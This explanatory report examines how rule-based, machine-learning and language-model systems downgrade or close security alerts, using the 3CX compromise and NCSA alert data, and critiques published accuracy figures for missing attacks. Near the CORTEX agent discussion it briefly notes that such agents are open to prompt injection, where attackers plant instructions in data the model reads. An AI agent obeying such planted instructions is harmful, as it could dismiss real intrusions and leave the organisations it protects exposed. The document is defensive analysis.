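# AI Systems That Downgrade Security Alerts: Human Override, Audit and the Risk of Missed Intrusions

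## What does it mean for an AI system to downgrade a security alert?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks. Detection software sends the team an alert whenever recorded activity matches a rule or model of suspicious behaviour. It often sends far more alerts than people can read, so other software makes the first decision on many of them. That software may rank an alert low, fold it into another, close it, or hide every future alert of the same kind. Each of these decisions is a downgrade, meaning that it delays human attention to an alert or makes it less likely. Fixed rules have long made these decisions, and statistical models and agents that run on large language models now make a growing share of them. Nearly all downgraded alerts are harmless, but a few come from real intrusions,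 and downgrading one of those can leave the intruder undisturbed.

### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023 attackers inserted malicious code into the desktop program of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses. The program still carried 3CX's valid digital signature, which computers normally use to confirm that software comes from its stated maker. The security company SentinelOne says it began to see a spike in detections of the program on 22 March. Its product quarantined the program by default because of the program's behaviour. Customers began posting about the warnings on 3CX's forum the same day, according to a later summary by ReversingLabs, another security company.

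3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, knew of the warnings, but security products had often flagged the program before, so "we didn’t take it that seriously", he told CyberScoop (*‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*). The company uploaded the file to VirusTotal, a site that runs files past many antivirus engines. None of them flagged it, and 3CX did not investigate further. Many customers also took the alerts for false positives and wrote exceptions into their security products, according to Fortinet, a security vendor. On 29 March CrowdStrike (2023) reported malicious activity from the signed program, including a small number of cases in which intruders were typing commands by hand, and suspected a North Korean group. 3CX told customers to uninstall the program only after that report.

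Huntress (2023) found that the malware waited seven days before contacting outside servers, which matches the delay between 22 and 29 March. An exception that a customer wrote in the first days could therefore still have been in force when the program began to fetch its final payload. The harm from such an exception depended on its scope. In a test by Fortinet, one alert fired on both the clean and the trojanised program because both open a listening port, and a customer could safely ignore that alert. A separate rule, against code that loads directly into memory, caught the final payload and very rarely fires by mistake. Elastic, also a vendor, warned customers never to add exceptions for 3CX alerts of this second kind.

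These companies sell detection products and had reason to show that their own had worked. But 3CX agreed in its security notice that antivirus products had flagged the program and in many cases removed it, and later conceded that its handling of alerts "needed significant improvement". People made the wrong decision here, and software then applied their exceptions automatically. An automated triage system would have had much the same evidence, all of it suggesting that the program was harmless: a valid signature, a history of false alarms and a clean second scan.

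### From telemetry to a decision

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that the SOCs followed a similar process. Computers, networks and accounts produce telemetry, the raw records of what happens on them. A central SIEM (security information and event management) system collects these records, along with output from security tools and background facts such as vulnerability scan results. When the combined data match a rule, the SIEM raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether it is real.

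An intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre in Illinois, shows these stages. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the centre's logs in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account that had no password. No detection rule matched the break-in. Two minutes later the server began probing outside machines, and the network monitor recorded the connections as telemetry. One host had contacted 250 others on the same port within five seconds, which matched a detection rule and triggered the first alert.

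Before triage, an alert usually has a severity rating that sets how soon anyone looks at it. Not all analysts rely on this rating. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of the 20 respondents said they processed alerts by severity rating and 58% by their knowledge of normal network activity. Triage is the first decision on the alert, which either closes it or escalates it to a person for investigation. By the time an analyst at NCSA recognised the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off, the server had made 1,069 login attempts against web services and more than 5,000 password-guessing connections, and the number of alerts had risen to 1,101.

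About a month earlier, scans from the same attacker's address on five different days had set off five alerts, which drew no particular attention. Closing them would have been defensible, since scans from the internet are constant and nearly all fail. An alert has to be judged on what is known at the time, and some alerts only become interesting afterwards.

### Five kinds of downgrade

Software can hide an alert in several ways, which differ considerably in what they hide and for how long.

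Lowering an alert's severity is the mildest form of downgrading. The alert stays in the queue with all its details but waits longer for review. If the queue never empties, an alert ranked low enough is effectively closed. Even a delay of a few hours can matter, since the NCSA attacker did all of that scanning and guessing in under three and a half hours.

Merging duplicates keeps an alert visible but removes detail. NCSA's monitor summarised repeated scanning in a single alert, so an attacker who probed 200 addresses produced one alert that didn't list the targets. Yang and colleagues could read the victim's address in only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts. They searched the raw connection logs for the rest, which raised the number of known victim addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000. Addresses can be recovered this way only while the raw logs exist, and NCSA deletes them after two years.

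Closing an alert ends the review of that alert only. The record remains, somebody can reopen it, and the next alert of the same kind will appear as usual. Suppression affects more alerts, because a standing rule hides every alert that fits a pattern, including alerts about future events, until the rule expires or somebody removes it. The exceptions for the 3CX program were suppressions, and the people who wrote them were in effect vouching for the program's future behaviour. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer who sells a drop-leaf table. Every sale set off an alarm for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The SOC could not simply switch off the alarm, because the alarm might also catch a real attack on the same customer.

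The most drastic measure is to discard telemetry before storage, usually to save money. Discarded records can't match a rule or trigger an alert, and investigators can't search them later. The loss is permanent and hard to notice because the alert queue looks no different. Something similar happened by accident at NCSA, where incident reports for two successful attacks mention network alerts that Yang and colleagues could no longer find because the log entries were gone.

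### Why volume forces some downgrading

NCSA's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The average was about 134,000 a day at first, and fell to about 25,000 after the centre tuned its rules and installed a router that automatically blocks addresses that trigger certain alerts. The router dealt with 44.9% of alerts without an analyst, which left about 13,764 a day for a SOC of nine people. If all nine spent eight hours on alerts every day of the year, they would have about 19 seconds for each one. These figures cover only network alerts, because Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from individual computers or from the centre's commercial tools.

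Under such a load, some alerts go unread even if nobody has decided to ignore them. Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025) cites a report by Vectra AI, according to which 62% of alerts are ignored for lack of capacity. Vectra AI sells detection software, so the figure needs some caution, but it is plausible given the NCSA arithmetic. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) argues for an alternative, which is to write more precise rules that raise fewer alerts. It repeats an earlier criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions. Better rules would reduce the number of alerts, but the rest would still need sorting, because many alerts come from rules that worked as intended.

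### How rare real attacks are

A lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms the team generated were false positives. The phrase became the paper's title, and the figure is the best known in this field, though nobody had measured it. Survey respondents' figures for their own work varied widely. One found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

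The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, the tool is wrong and nothing relevant to security has happened. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly detects what it was written to detect, but the activity is legitimate. For instance, a rule that looks for outdated and vulnerable versions of Java will fire all day at a company that knowingly runs old Java to support an old system. Analysts attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

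Yang and colleagues put numbers on this. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

- 48.91% were benign triggers, such as security tests by outside contractors and failures in the logging system.
- 27.37% were attack attempts that failed.
- 23.72% had no cause that the researchers could establish.
- 0.01%, or 1,114 alerts, belonged to attacks that succeeded.

That last figure amounts to about one alert in 13,000. The true rate may be higher, since the unexplained quarter could include attacks that the SOC missed. The data also come from a single research centre with an unusually open network, so the rate among alerts from laptops or office accounts may be quite different.

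Benign triggers are difficult to filter out automatically because the fact that makes them benign is often missing from the alert. The researchers needed two SOC analysts and extensive manual work to identify them. They found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts with no ready explanation. Some were legitimate scanners that other units had set up without properly telling the SOC, and some belonged to SOC members who had not documented them. An intrusion can also look like an internal machine scanning its neighbours, so a triage system needs information about who runs the machine and why to tell the two apart.

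### Measuring triage

Four measures describe how well triage handles this mixture. Recall is the share of attack alerts that triage escalates. The false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts that it dismisses, or one minus recall. Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that are benign, and investigation load is the share of all alerts that triage sends to people. The table uses these measures to compare a system that sorts alerts with one that closes them all, on an invented day with 10,000 alerts, of which 20 come from attacks.

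| | Selective triage | Close everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 16 | 0 |
| Attack alerts dismissed | 4 | 20 |
| Benign alerts escalated | 484 | 0 |
| Benign alerts dismissed | 9,496 | 9,980 |
| Recall | 80% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Investigation load | 5% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 95.1% | 99.8% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is higher for the system that closes every alert without investigation. That system uses no analyst time and is right 99.8% of the time because 99.8% of the alerts are benign. At NCSA's measured rate, the same policy would be more than 99.99% accurate. Negative predictive value is hardly more informative when attacks are this rare. It differs by less than a fifth of a percentage point between the two systems, although one catches 16 attack alerts and the other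 catches none. Recall shows the difference clearly, but it needs to be read alongside investigation load, because a system that escalates everything has perfect recall without reducing analysts' work.

Recall in turn depends on what counts as an attack. If failed attempts count, more than a quarter of NCSA's alerts were attack alerts, and a system could score well by recognising routine internet scans. If only successful attacks count, there were 1,114 attack alerts, of which 1,101 came from the database intrusion of November 2021. Another 12 came from the abuse of an open port for a denial-of-service attack, and one from cryptocurrency mining on an internal account. A system that escalated every alert from the database intrusion and closed the other 13 would have a recall of 98.8% despite missing two of the three attacks.

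Attacks that raise no alert are not included in the calculation. Of the 11 successful attacks at NCSA between 2018 and 2022, Yang and colleagues found four that the network alerts could not have revealed. Users noticed two of them, and NCSA learned of the other two from sources outside the monitoring system, such as a mailing list for network administrators.

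## How does automated triage decide what to rank low, suppress or close?

Triage software gathers facts about an alert, turns them into a score or verdict, and applies a cut-off that determines whether and when a person sees the alert. The main methods differ in the facts they use. Some add up points for severity and context, while others predict what an analyst would have decided. Others judge an alert by the events around it, or have a language model look up evidence before it gives a verdict. With every method, someone has to choose the cut-off, which determines how much risk the organisation accepts.

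### Risk scores

The simplest method is to score each alert, usually using the severity of the detection rule, the importance of the affected machine or account, and threat intelligence (lists of addresses, files and techniques associated with known attackers). Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that an organisation without a usable inventory of its machines is unlikely to gain much from such scores.

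Risk-based alerting is a common form of automated triage, especially among users of the SIEM Splunk. As Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, the system first scores every alert, often based on the rule's severity. It can then raise the score if the machine is especially important, such as the server that manages a company's logins. Finally, it groups the alerts by machine or user and notifies an analyst only if a group passes some limit, such as three different rules firing within a day. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be harmless, but on the same machine on the same day they could mean malware. Alerts that never push a machine or user over the limit stay in the database, and no one has to review them.

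Uetz and colleagues turned this method into a ranking and tested it on eight sets of labelled alerts, seven from test networks and one from a real company with a simulated attack. They left out the adjustment for important machines because it is subjective. Each alert received five scores between 0 and 1, for severity, the number of nearby alerts, the variety of rules that fired, rarity and irregular timing. The final score was a weighted average of these, in which variety received 44% of the weight on average and severity 12%.

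The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, and ranking by the combined score averaged 0.92. In one set of 1,819 alerts, 51 came from an attack. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 50 of them, while the top tenth by severity contained 7.7 on average. A random tenth would contain about five.

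A combined score may rank the first alert of an intrusion low until more alerts arrive near it. The best version in the test also used later alerts, which means waiting about half an hour before scoring. With only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75. Intruders who know the time window can space out their steps, though Uetz and colleagues point out that a single step often triggers several rules at once. Ranking rare alerts above common ones can also fail. In one dataset, the attack set off 7,661 alerts, a third of the total, and ranking by rarity put almost all of them below the harmless ones.

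Threat intelligence mostly helps against attacks that somebody has already reported. In a points system, the clean VirusTotal scan of the 3CX program would probably have lowered its score.

### Classifiers trained on analysts' verdicts

A classifier learns its weights from past decisions. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one that the security company Sophos uses in the SOC it runs for its customers. Two of the three authors work at Sophos, so this evidence comes from the vendor.

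AACT's input is mostly a record of what analysts did with similar alerts. For each kind of alert, it calculates the share that analysts investigated over the last day, week and month, both for that customer and across all customers. It does the same for each user, machine or other entity in the alert, and keeps the highest figure. It also uses the time since this kind of alert last appeared and how late in an attack the suspicious technique usually comes. A model made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to estimate the probability that an analyst would open an investigation. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert before it reaches the queue. Otherwise, it ranks the alert for review.

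Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36% from a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed and that people reviewed. For all but two of the false negatives, other alerts from the same incident still reached an analyst.

How well a model ranks alerts depends heavily on its inputs. *CT0* (2026) tested a model that used only alert signatures and rough counts. The model picked about a quarter of 47,064 groups of alerts for review, and its selection contained only 6.0% of the groups that belonged to attacks. A random quarter would have contained about 25%, and sorting by counts alone found 42.4%.

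### How past mistakes return

AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, not whether the alert comes from an attack. At Sophos, any alert that an analyst leaves out of an investigation immediately receives the label "benign". If the analyst overlooked an attack, the data records the mistake as a correct closure. This lowers the investigation rate for later alerts of the same kind or about the same machine, which makes the system more likely to close them. The counts behind this rate lag by at most five minutes, so one wrong verdict can affect the next alert from the same intruder. AACT completely missed two incidents, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to wrong labels from analysts.

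Correct verdicts can mislead a classifier as well. One that had learned from the 3CX program's earlier false alarms, for instance, would probably have closed the real alerts too. New kinds of alert are a related problem because AACT sets the investigation rate to zero for any kind a customer has never had before, the same value as for a kind that analysts always close. Other inputs, such as the time since the last such alert, may help the model tell the two apart.

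Automatic closure makes these errors harder to correct, because people stop seeing the alerts that would contradict them. AACT has two safeguards. Its developers exclude its own closures from the training data, which removed 728,834 of the 1.2 million alerts in one six-month dataset. The system also sends people a sample of every kind of alert that it would otherwise have closed. This sampling helps only if the reviewers notice what earlier analysts missed. If a whole team wrongly believes that a certain alert is noise, its members are likely to give the sampled alerts the same wrong label.

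*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists inaccurate labels among the common pitfalls, and recommends cleaning the data or using training methods that tolerate errors. These remedies probably work better against scattered labelling errors than against errors that all the analysts habitually make. The problem also affects language models. *REFINE* (2026) presents a system that condenses analysts' decisions into a single explicit standard and rejects changes that would cause high-risk alerts to be missed. Such a standard makes triage more consistent, but it will omit any threat that none of the analysts recognised.

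### Correlation and clustering

Some alerts only make sense alongside other events. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) presents an early system that uses this context to rank alerts. For each alert, NoDoze builds a graph of the events that caused it and followed from it, such as one program starting another. It scores each link by how unusual it is in that organisation, then spreads the scores along the graph, so an ordinary action can be rated suspicious if a strange one led to it. The chain's total score determines the alert's rank. On a set of 364 alerts, NoDoze cut false alarms by 86% and saved more than 90 hours of analysts' time.

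This approach needs detailed records from every computer, and an intruder who sticks to common administrative actions may produce a chain that looks ordinary. It can also be slow. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that Kairos, a later graph system, processes eight alerts per second, or about 700,000 a day. Sensors on the computers of a security company's customers can raise tens of millions of alerts a day.

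DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, compares sequences of alerts. A neural network estimates how relevant each earlier alert on the same machine is to a given alert, and a second component groups similar sequences. Analysts then examine some sequences from each group and label the whole group, and the software can close new sequences that match a group labelled benign. In its original evaluation, according to Ndichu and colleagues, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases.

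Turcotte and colleagues got a much worse result for DeepCASE when they compared it with their own system on public test data. DeepCASE missed 33% of attack alerts, if those it gave no verdict on are counted as misses. On average it gave no verdict on 8,558 of 127,152 alerts, and 6,389 of those 8,558 came from attacks. If a SOC sends such alerts to people, it is fairer to count only the attack alerts that DeepCASE judged, of which it caught 93.2%.

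A system can group alerts without dismissing any of them. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) treats grouping as an alternative to filtering, because an analyst can work through related alerts together. Grouping becomes dangerous when one benign verdict covers a whole group, because an attack that resembles the grouped alerts is also judged benign.

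### Language-model agents

The methods above can use only data that somebody has set up in advance, but the fact that makes an alert harmless is often outside that data, as the NCSA alerts showed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) requires checking this local context before dismissing a benign trigger. An agent built on a language model can search the SIEM and other systems for such facts before it decides.

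Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, split this work among several agents. Four of the seven work at the security company Fluency Security. The process has four stages:

1. An orchestrator starts the process and controls the handoffs between the other agents.
2. A behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert and assigns it to one or more of seven workflows, such as unusual cloud logins, new user accounts or suspicious commands.
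3. An agent for each chosen workflow collects evidence with fixed tools, which can retrieve a user's record, details of a machine or raw logs. It then applies that workflow's criteria.
4. A reasoning agent compares the findings, gives a verdict and writes a report with its evidence.

Suppose an account logs in from Chicago and, 40 minutes later, from Singapore. The second agent would choose the impossible-travel workflow, and the third would look up both logins and check whether they were more than 500 miles apart and too close in time for a real journey. Other workflows have cruder criteria. For example, the workflow for unusual logins to online applications needs at least three abnormal triggers, so an intruder who sets off only two would stay below the threshold.

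CORTEX escalates an alert if any one workflow recommends it. This policy is cautious, but it depends on which workflows the second agent chooses to run, since a workflow that never runs can't trigger an escalation. If no workflow escalates the alert, CORTEX puts it in one of four "non-actionable" categories: expected behaviour, faulty rules, faulty data, or "Undetermined", which is for insufficient evidence. CORTEX can therefore dismiss an alert because a log was missing or a search returned nothing, though neither is good evidence that the alert is harmless.

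Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools, using investigations from real SOCs. For alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78, up from 0.66 for the single agent. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of escalated alerts that needed action), so 0.78 could mean 70% recall and 88% precision, or the reverse. The main results do not include recall.

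The false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but it is defined by non-actionable verdicts that turned out to be wrong. Taken literally, it would measure wrongly dismissed alerts, so it is unclear how many real attacks CORTEX missed.

The extra work took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, and used nearly six times as many tokens. At that speed, NCSA's 13,764 remaining alerts a day would keep about 24 copies of the system running around the clock. That is feasible, but it gives a SOC a reason to close most alerts first with faster, less computationally intensive methods. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to unfamiliar data, incomplete search results and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions to the model in the data it reads.

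### When closing an alert is worth the risk

All these systems need a cut-off, and a simple cost comparison gives one. Let p be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack, c the cost of reviewing the alert, r the chance that the reviewer would catch the attack, and L the loss that catching it at this point would prevent.

Closing the alert has an expected cost of pL. Reviewing it costs c, plus p(1 − r)L for attacks that the reviewer misses. Closing is cheaper when

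pL < c + p(1 − r)L,

which simplifies to

p < c/(rL).

If c = $20, L = $2 million and r = 0.8, the threshold is 20/1,600,000, or 0.00125%, which is one attack in 80,000 alerts. These values are illustrative. The $20 for c is the cost of 16 minutes at $75 an hour, since triage at Sophos usually takes between 1 and 16 minutes. The $2 million for L is part of the average cost of a data breach, which a 2024 IBM estimate cited by Ndichu and colleagues puts at $4.88 million, because catching an attack early might avert some of that cost.

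A verdict of "99% sure benign" leaves a 1% chance of an attack, which is 800 times the threshold. Among 1,000 such alerts, ten would come from attacks. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $20,000. If the ten alerts came from separate attacks, the reviews would catch eight of those attacks and avert $16 million in losses.

Nobody knows L, because it varies with the machine and the attacker, and most organisations have few breaches from which to estimate it. The table shows how much the value of L matters when c and r are unchanged.

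| Loss averted by a catch (L) | Close only if p is below | Equivalent to one attack in | Excess risk of a "99% sure" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.125% | 800 alerts | 8 times |
| $200,000 | 0.0125% | 8,000 alerts | 80 times |
| $2 million | 0.00125% | 80,000 alerts | 800 times |
| $20 million | 0.000125% | 800,000 alerts | 8,000 times |

The threshold varies by a factor of 1,000, so the rule can't supply a precise cut-off, as the objection says. But 99% confidence that an alert is benign isn't enough to skip review in any row of the table. At the same review cost and catch rate, it would be enough only if L, the loss averted by a catch, were less than $2,500. The review cost or catch rate would have to change a lot to alter that result. Even if a review cost $100 and caught only half of attacks, the threshold at an L of $200,000 would be 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% risk that remains.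 A team can therefore settle many cases with a rough value of L for each class of machine.

The rule does not imply that people should review every alert. NCSA had three known successful attacks among 14.4 million alerts. Reviewing them all at $20 each would have cost $288 million, while catching all three attacks would have averted at most $6 million in losses, using the illustrative figures. The $6 million counts each attack once, however many alerts it set off, because one timely catch can stop the whole intrusion. For the same reason, L is smaller for an alert if others from the same attack are likely to reach an analyst.

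The cost of a review, c, may also be higher than the analyst's wages. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) point out in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* that needless escalations delay more serious investigations when analysts' time is limited. In a SOC with a full queue, c therefore includes the value of whatever the analyst would have found in the next alert. Such a SOC does best to review the alerts with the highest rpL per minute of review until time runs out. Some unread alerts may still be above the $20 threshold, in which case hiring more staff would pay for itself.

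### Calibration

The rule works only if p is a real probability. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 1% of the alerts it gives a 1% chance of attack do come from attacks. Many triage outputs are not real probabilities. The risk scores that Uetz and colleagues tested average around 0.5 by design, although most alerts are harmless, and CORTEX gives a category and a rationale but no probability.

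Even a well-made probability can be wrong for a particular SOC, because it depends on how common attacks were in the data behind it. In an example from *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a model that assumes equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests gives a 90% chance of attack, which corresponds to only about 0.9% where one request in 1,000 is an attack. With the same correction, a "99% sure benign" verdict, meaning a 1% chance of attack, becomes a chance of about 0.001%, just under the threshold for an L of $2 million. If the 1% already reflected the SOC's own attack rate, the risk would be 800 times that threshold.

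Correcting for frequency does not help with unfamiliar attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues mixed seven families of known web attacks into real browsing traffic and trained detectors with one family left out each time. One detector was ModernBERT, a small language model. When its training included path traversal attacks, which try to read files outside a website's folder, it escalated nearly all of them. When that family was left out, it gave between 37% and 60% of these attacks, depending on the training run, a probability below 5% of being malicious. It was still well calibrated on the families in its training data, so testing it on those families would not have revealed the problem.

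Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, received no such training and performed much better. They escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family and about 5% of harmless requests. But their makers have not disclosed the training data, which may well include these public attacks. The experiment used individual web requests instead of SOC alerts, but a classifier trained on past alerts faces the same difficulty with a new attack technique.

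Very small probabilities are also difficult to check. At a threshold of one in 80,000, a SOC would need several hundred thousand closed alerts with reliable labels to see a handful of attacks. CORTEX's whole dataset has several thousand investigations, far fewer than that.

### A test of cost-based thresholds

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested calibration together with a cost-based threshold in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. Their threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack. This equals c/(rL) if a false alarm costs c and a missed attack costs rL − c. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.09%.

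The study trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, and treated each test record as an alert. It then simulated analysts using three displays. The baseline display showed only a label, and the analyst escalated at a probability of 50%. The "misaligned" display showed the raw probability, and the analyst escalated only at 70%. The "aligned" display showed a calibrated probability and recommended escalation at 9.09%. The total penalty was ten points for each missed attack and one for each false alarm.

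| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

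The aligned display cut the cost by a factor of about six for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest, but it produced roughly 50% more false alarms than the baseline. The evidence against the misaligned display is weaker, because although it made logistic regression much worse, it barely changed the random forest's misses and slightly reduced the total cost.

The aligned display changed both the calibration and the threshold, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Much of the gain may come from escalating at 9% instead of 50%. The design also had a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, but this rule has no effect because those alerts are already above the 9% threshold.

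The result held for ratios of missed-attack cost to review cost between 5:1 and 20:1, but these ratios assume that a missed attack costs very little. If a review costs $20, a ratio of 10:1 values a missed attack at $200. The illustrative figures above imply a ratio of about 80,000:1, far outside the tested range.

The simulated analysts also followed their cut-offs exactly, which real analysts may not do. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study of how people respond to the three displays, with 40 participants (25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners), but have left it for future work.

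## What do published accuracy figures say about missed attacks?

Few published accuracy figures show how many attacks a triage system misses. Researchers who stage attacks can count the misses, which have ranged from none to more than half of the attack alerts. Vendors usually publish a single percentage that either covers harmless alerts as well as attacks or measures how often the software agrees with analysts. To compare these figures, a reader needs to know who measured them, on which alerts, how the real attacks were identified, and what each percentage is a share of.

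### SIR-Bench

Amazon Web Services tested its own investigation agent on 794 cases. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (*SIR-Bench*, 2026) built these cases from 129 incident patterns in the company's security response records. They set up cloud environments to match the patterns and carried out attacks there, so they knew which cases were real attacks. A language model wrote variations, and security engineers rejected about 15% of them. The harmless cases are legitimate activities that look suspicious, such as routine administrative work.

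Of the 475 attacks, the agent missed 14, a false-negative rate of 2.9%. It correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 harmless cases and raised false alarms on the other 85. Both results are averages over ten runs. The separate results for four types of attack also add up to 14 misses, but they imply about 100 false alarms instead of 85.

Treating the 475 attacks as independent gives a sampling-error range of about 1.8% to 4.9% for the true miss rate. The real uncertainty is larger because there are about six cases per pattern, and an agent that misses one version of an attack may well miss the others.

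About 60% of the cases are attacks, far more than in a SOC's raw alert queue. Recall could be the same in such a queue if the attacks there were equally easy to recognise, but the workload would be very different. With NCSA's 13,764 alerts a day, a system that escalates 26.6% of harmless alerts would send people more than 3,600 alerts a day.

Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with human analysts, who they say catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They cite only "SOC operational data" for these figures, and don't state how many analysts or cases it covers or how anyone found the attacks the analysts missed. Their combined score for humans, 0.86, follows from the midpoints of the two ranges, so it adds no evidence. They also report no test in which analysts triaged the same cases as the agent under normal working conditions. The human figures may be roughly right,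 but they aren't enough to conclude that the agent catches more attacks than people do.

### One attack, 400 runs

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, used two half-hour sets of logs from one web server, one from a staged attack and the other from a quiet period. Each run began with an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". A language model chose searches of the logs, summarised the results in a second call, and in a third call either gave a verdict or requested one more round. Four inexpensive models each did 100 runs on each set.

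| Model | Attack: "malicious" | Attack: "benign" | Attack: "uncertain" | Quiet period: "benign" | Quiet period: "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 6% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 15% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 2% | 85% | 14% |

The models identified the attack in 93% of runs on average and wrongly cleared it in at most 4%. GPT-5-mini never missed it, but it never cleared the quiet period either, so it would have saved analysts no work. Without the searches, when the models had only the alert and a short overview of the logs, none ever labelled the attack malicious.

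All 400 attack runs used the same attack, so they show how consistent the models are but not how many kinds of attack the models would catch. The attack was also fairly obvious, with 286 failed logins to one account. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that a single scenario with an imagined alert doesn't capture the diversity of real logs.

GPT-5-mini did much worse in *I2C-GRPO* (2026), which used it as a comparison model for triaging denial-of-service alerts. The test set had 1,400 alerts about network traffic. GPT-5-mini caught 76% of the 400 malicious alerts and missed about 96. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't have a single cause, but a model's miss rate on one set of alerts is a poor guide to its performance on another.

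### Perfect scores and small samples

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rules with a small language model on six invented alerts. The rules had a recall of 0.75, and the model had a perfect score. With only six alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean the rules caught three of four attacks, so the difference in recall is one alert.

Lazer and colleagues conclude that language-model triage can reduce missed detections without losing precision. They built the system to illustrate feasibility, and six alerts are too few to show much more than that. A system that misses half of all attacks would still catch four out of four attacks about once in 16 tries.

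Accuracy alone can also be misleading in larger tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was 98% accurate on 100 alerts, half of them attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 96% accurate. Both of GPT-5's errors were missed attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 attacks and made its four errors on harmless alerts, so a SOC mainly concerned about missed attacks might prefer the less accurate model.

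### Rapid7's 99.93%

The security company Rapid7 has used the figure 99.93% for several different measures. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) also calls it a "benign alert closure rate". In Rapid7's *Helping us help you* (2025), it is simply the "accuracy" of triage. A press release from Rapid7 states that the software "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy". These phrases could refer to three things:

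- the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is accuracy in the usual sense
- the share of harmless alerts that the software closes, which doesn't involve attacks at all
- the share of closed alerts that are harmless, which is the negative predictive value

Suppose 100 of 100,000 alerts come from attacks, and the software closes every harmless alert and 70 of the attack alerts. It is right about 99,930 alerts, so its accuracy is 99.93%. Of the 99,970 alerts it closed, 99,900 were harmless, so its negative predictive value is also 99.93%. Both figures are this high even though the software missed 70% of the attack alerts. Rapid7's miss rate may be far lower, but the published figure can't show whether it is.

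The number of alerts behind the figure is also unclear. In its post about InsightIDR, its SIEM, Rapid7 gives the volume as more than 8 trillion alerts a week. In an earlier copy of the post, Rapid7 (2025) gave nearly 5 trillion, with the same 99.93%. Rapid7 also estimates that triage saves its analysts more than 200 hours a week. To review 8 trillion alerts in 200 hours, people would have to handle about 11 million a second. The trillions therefore probably count raw events, and the 99.93% probably comes from a much smaller set of alerts. Rapid7 doesn't say how large that set was, how many attacks it contained or how anyone checked the verdicts.

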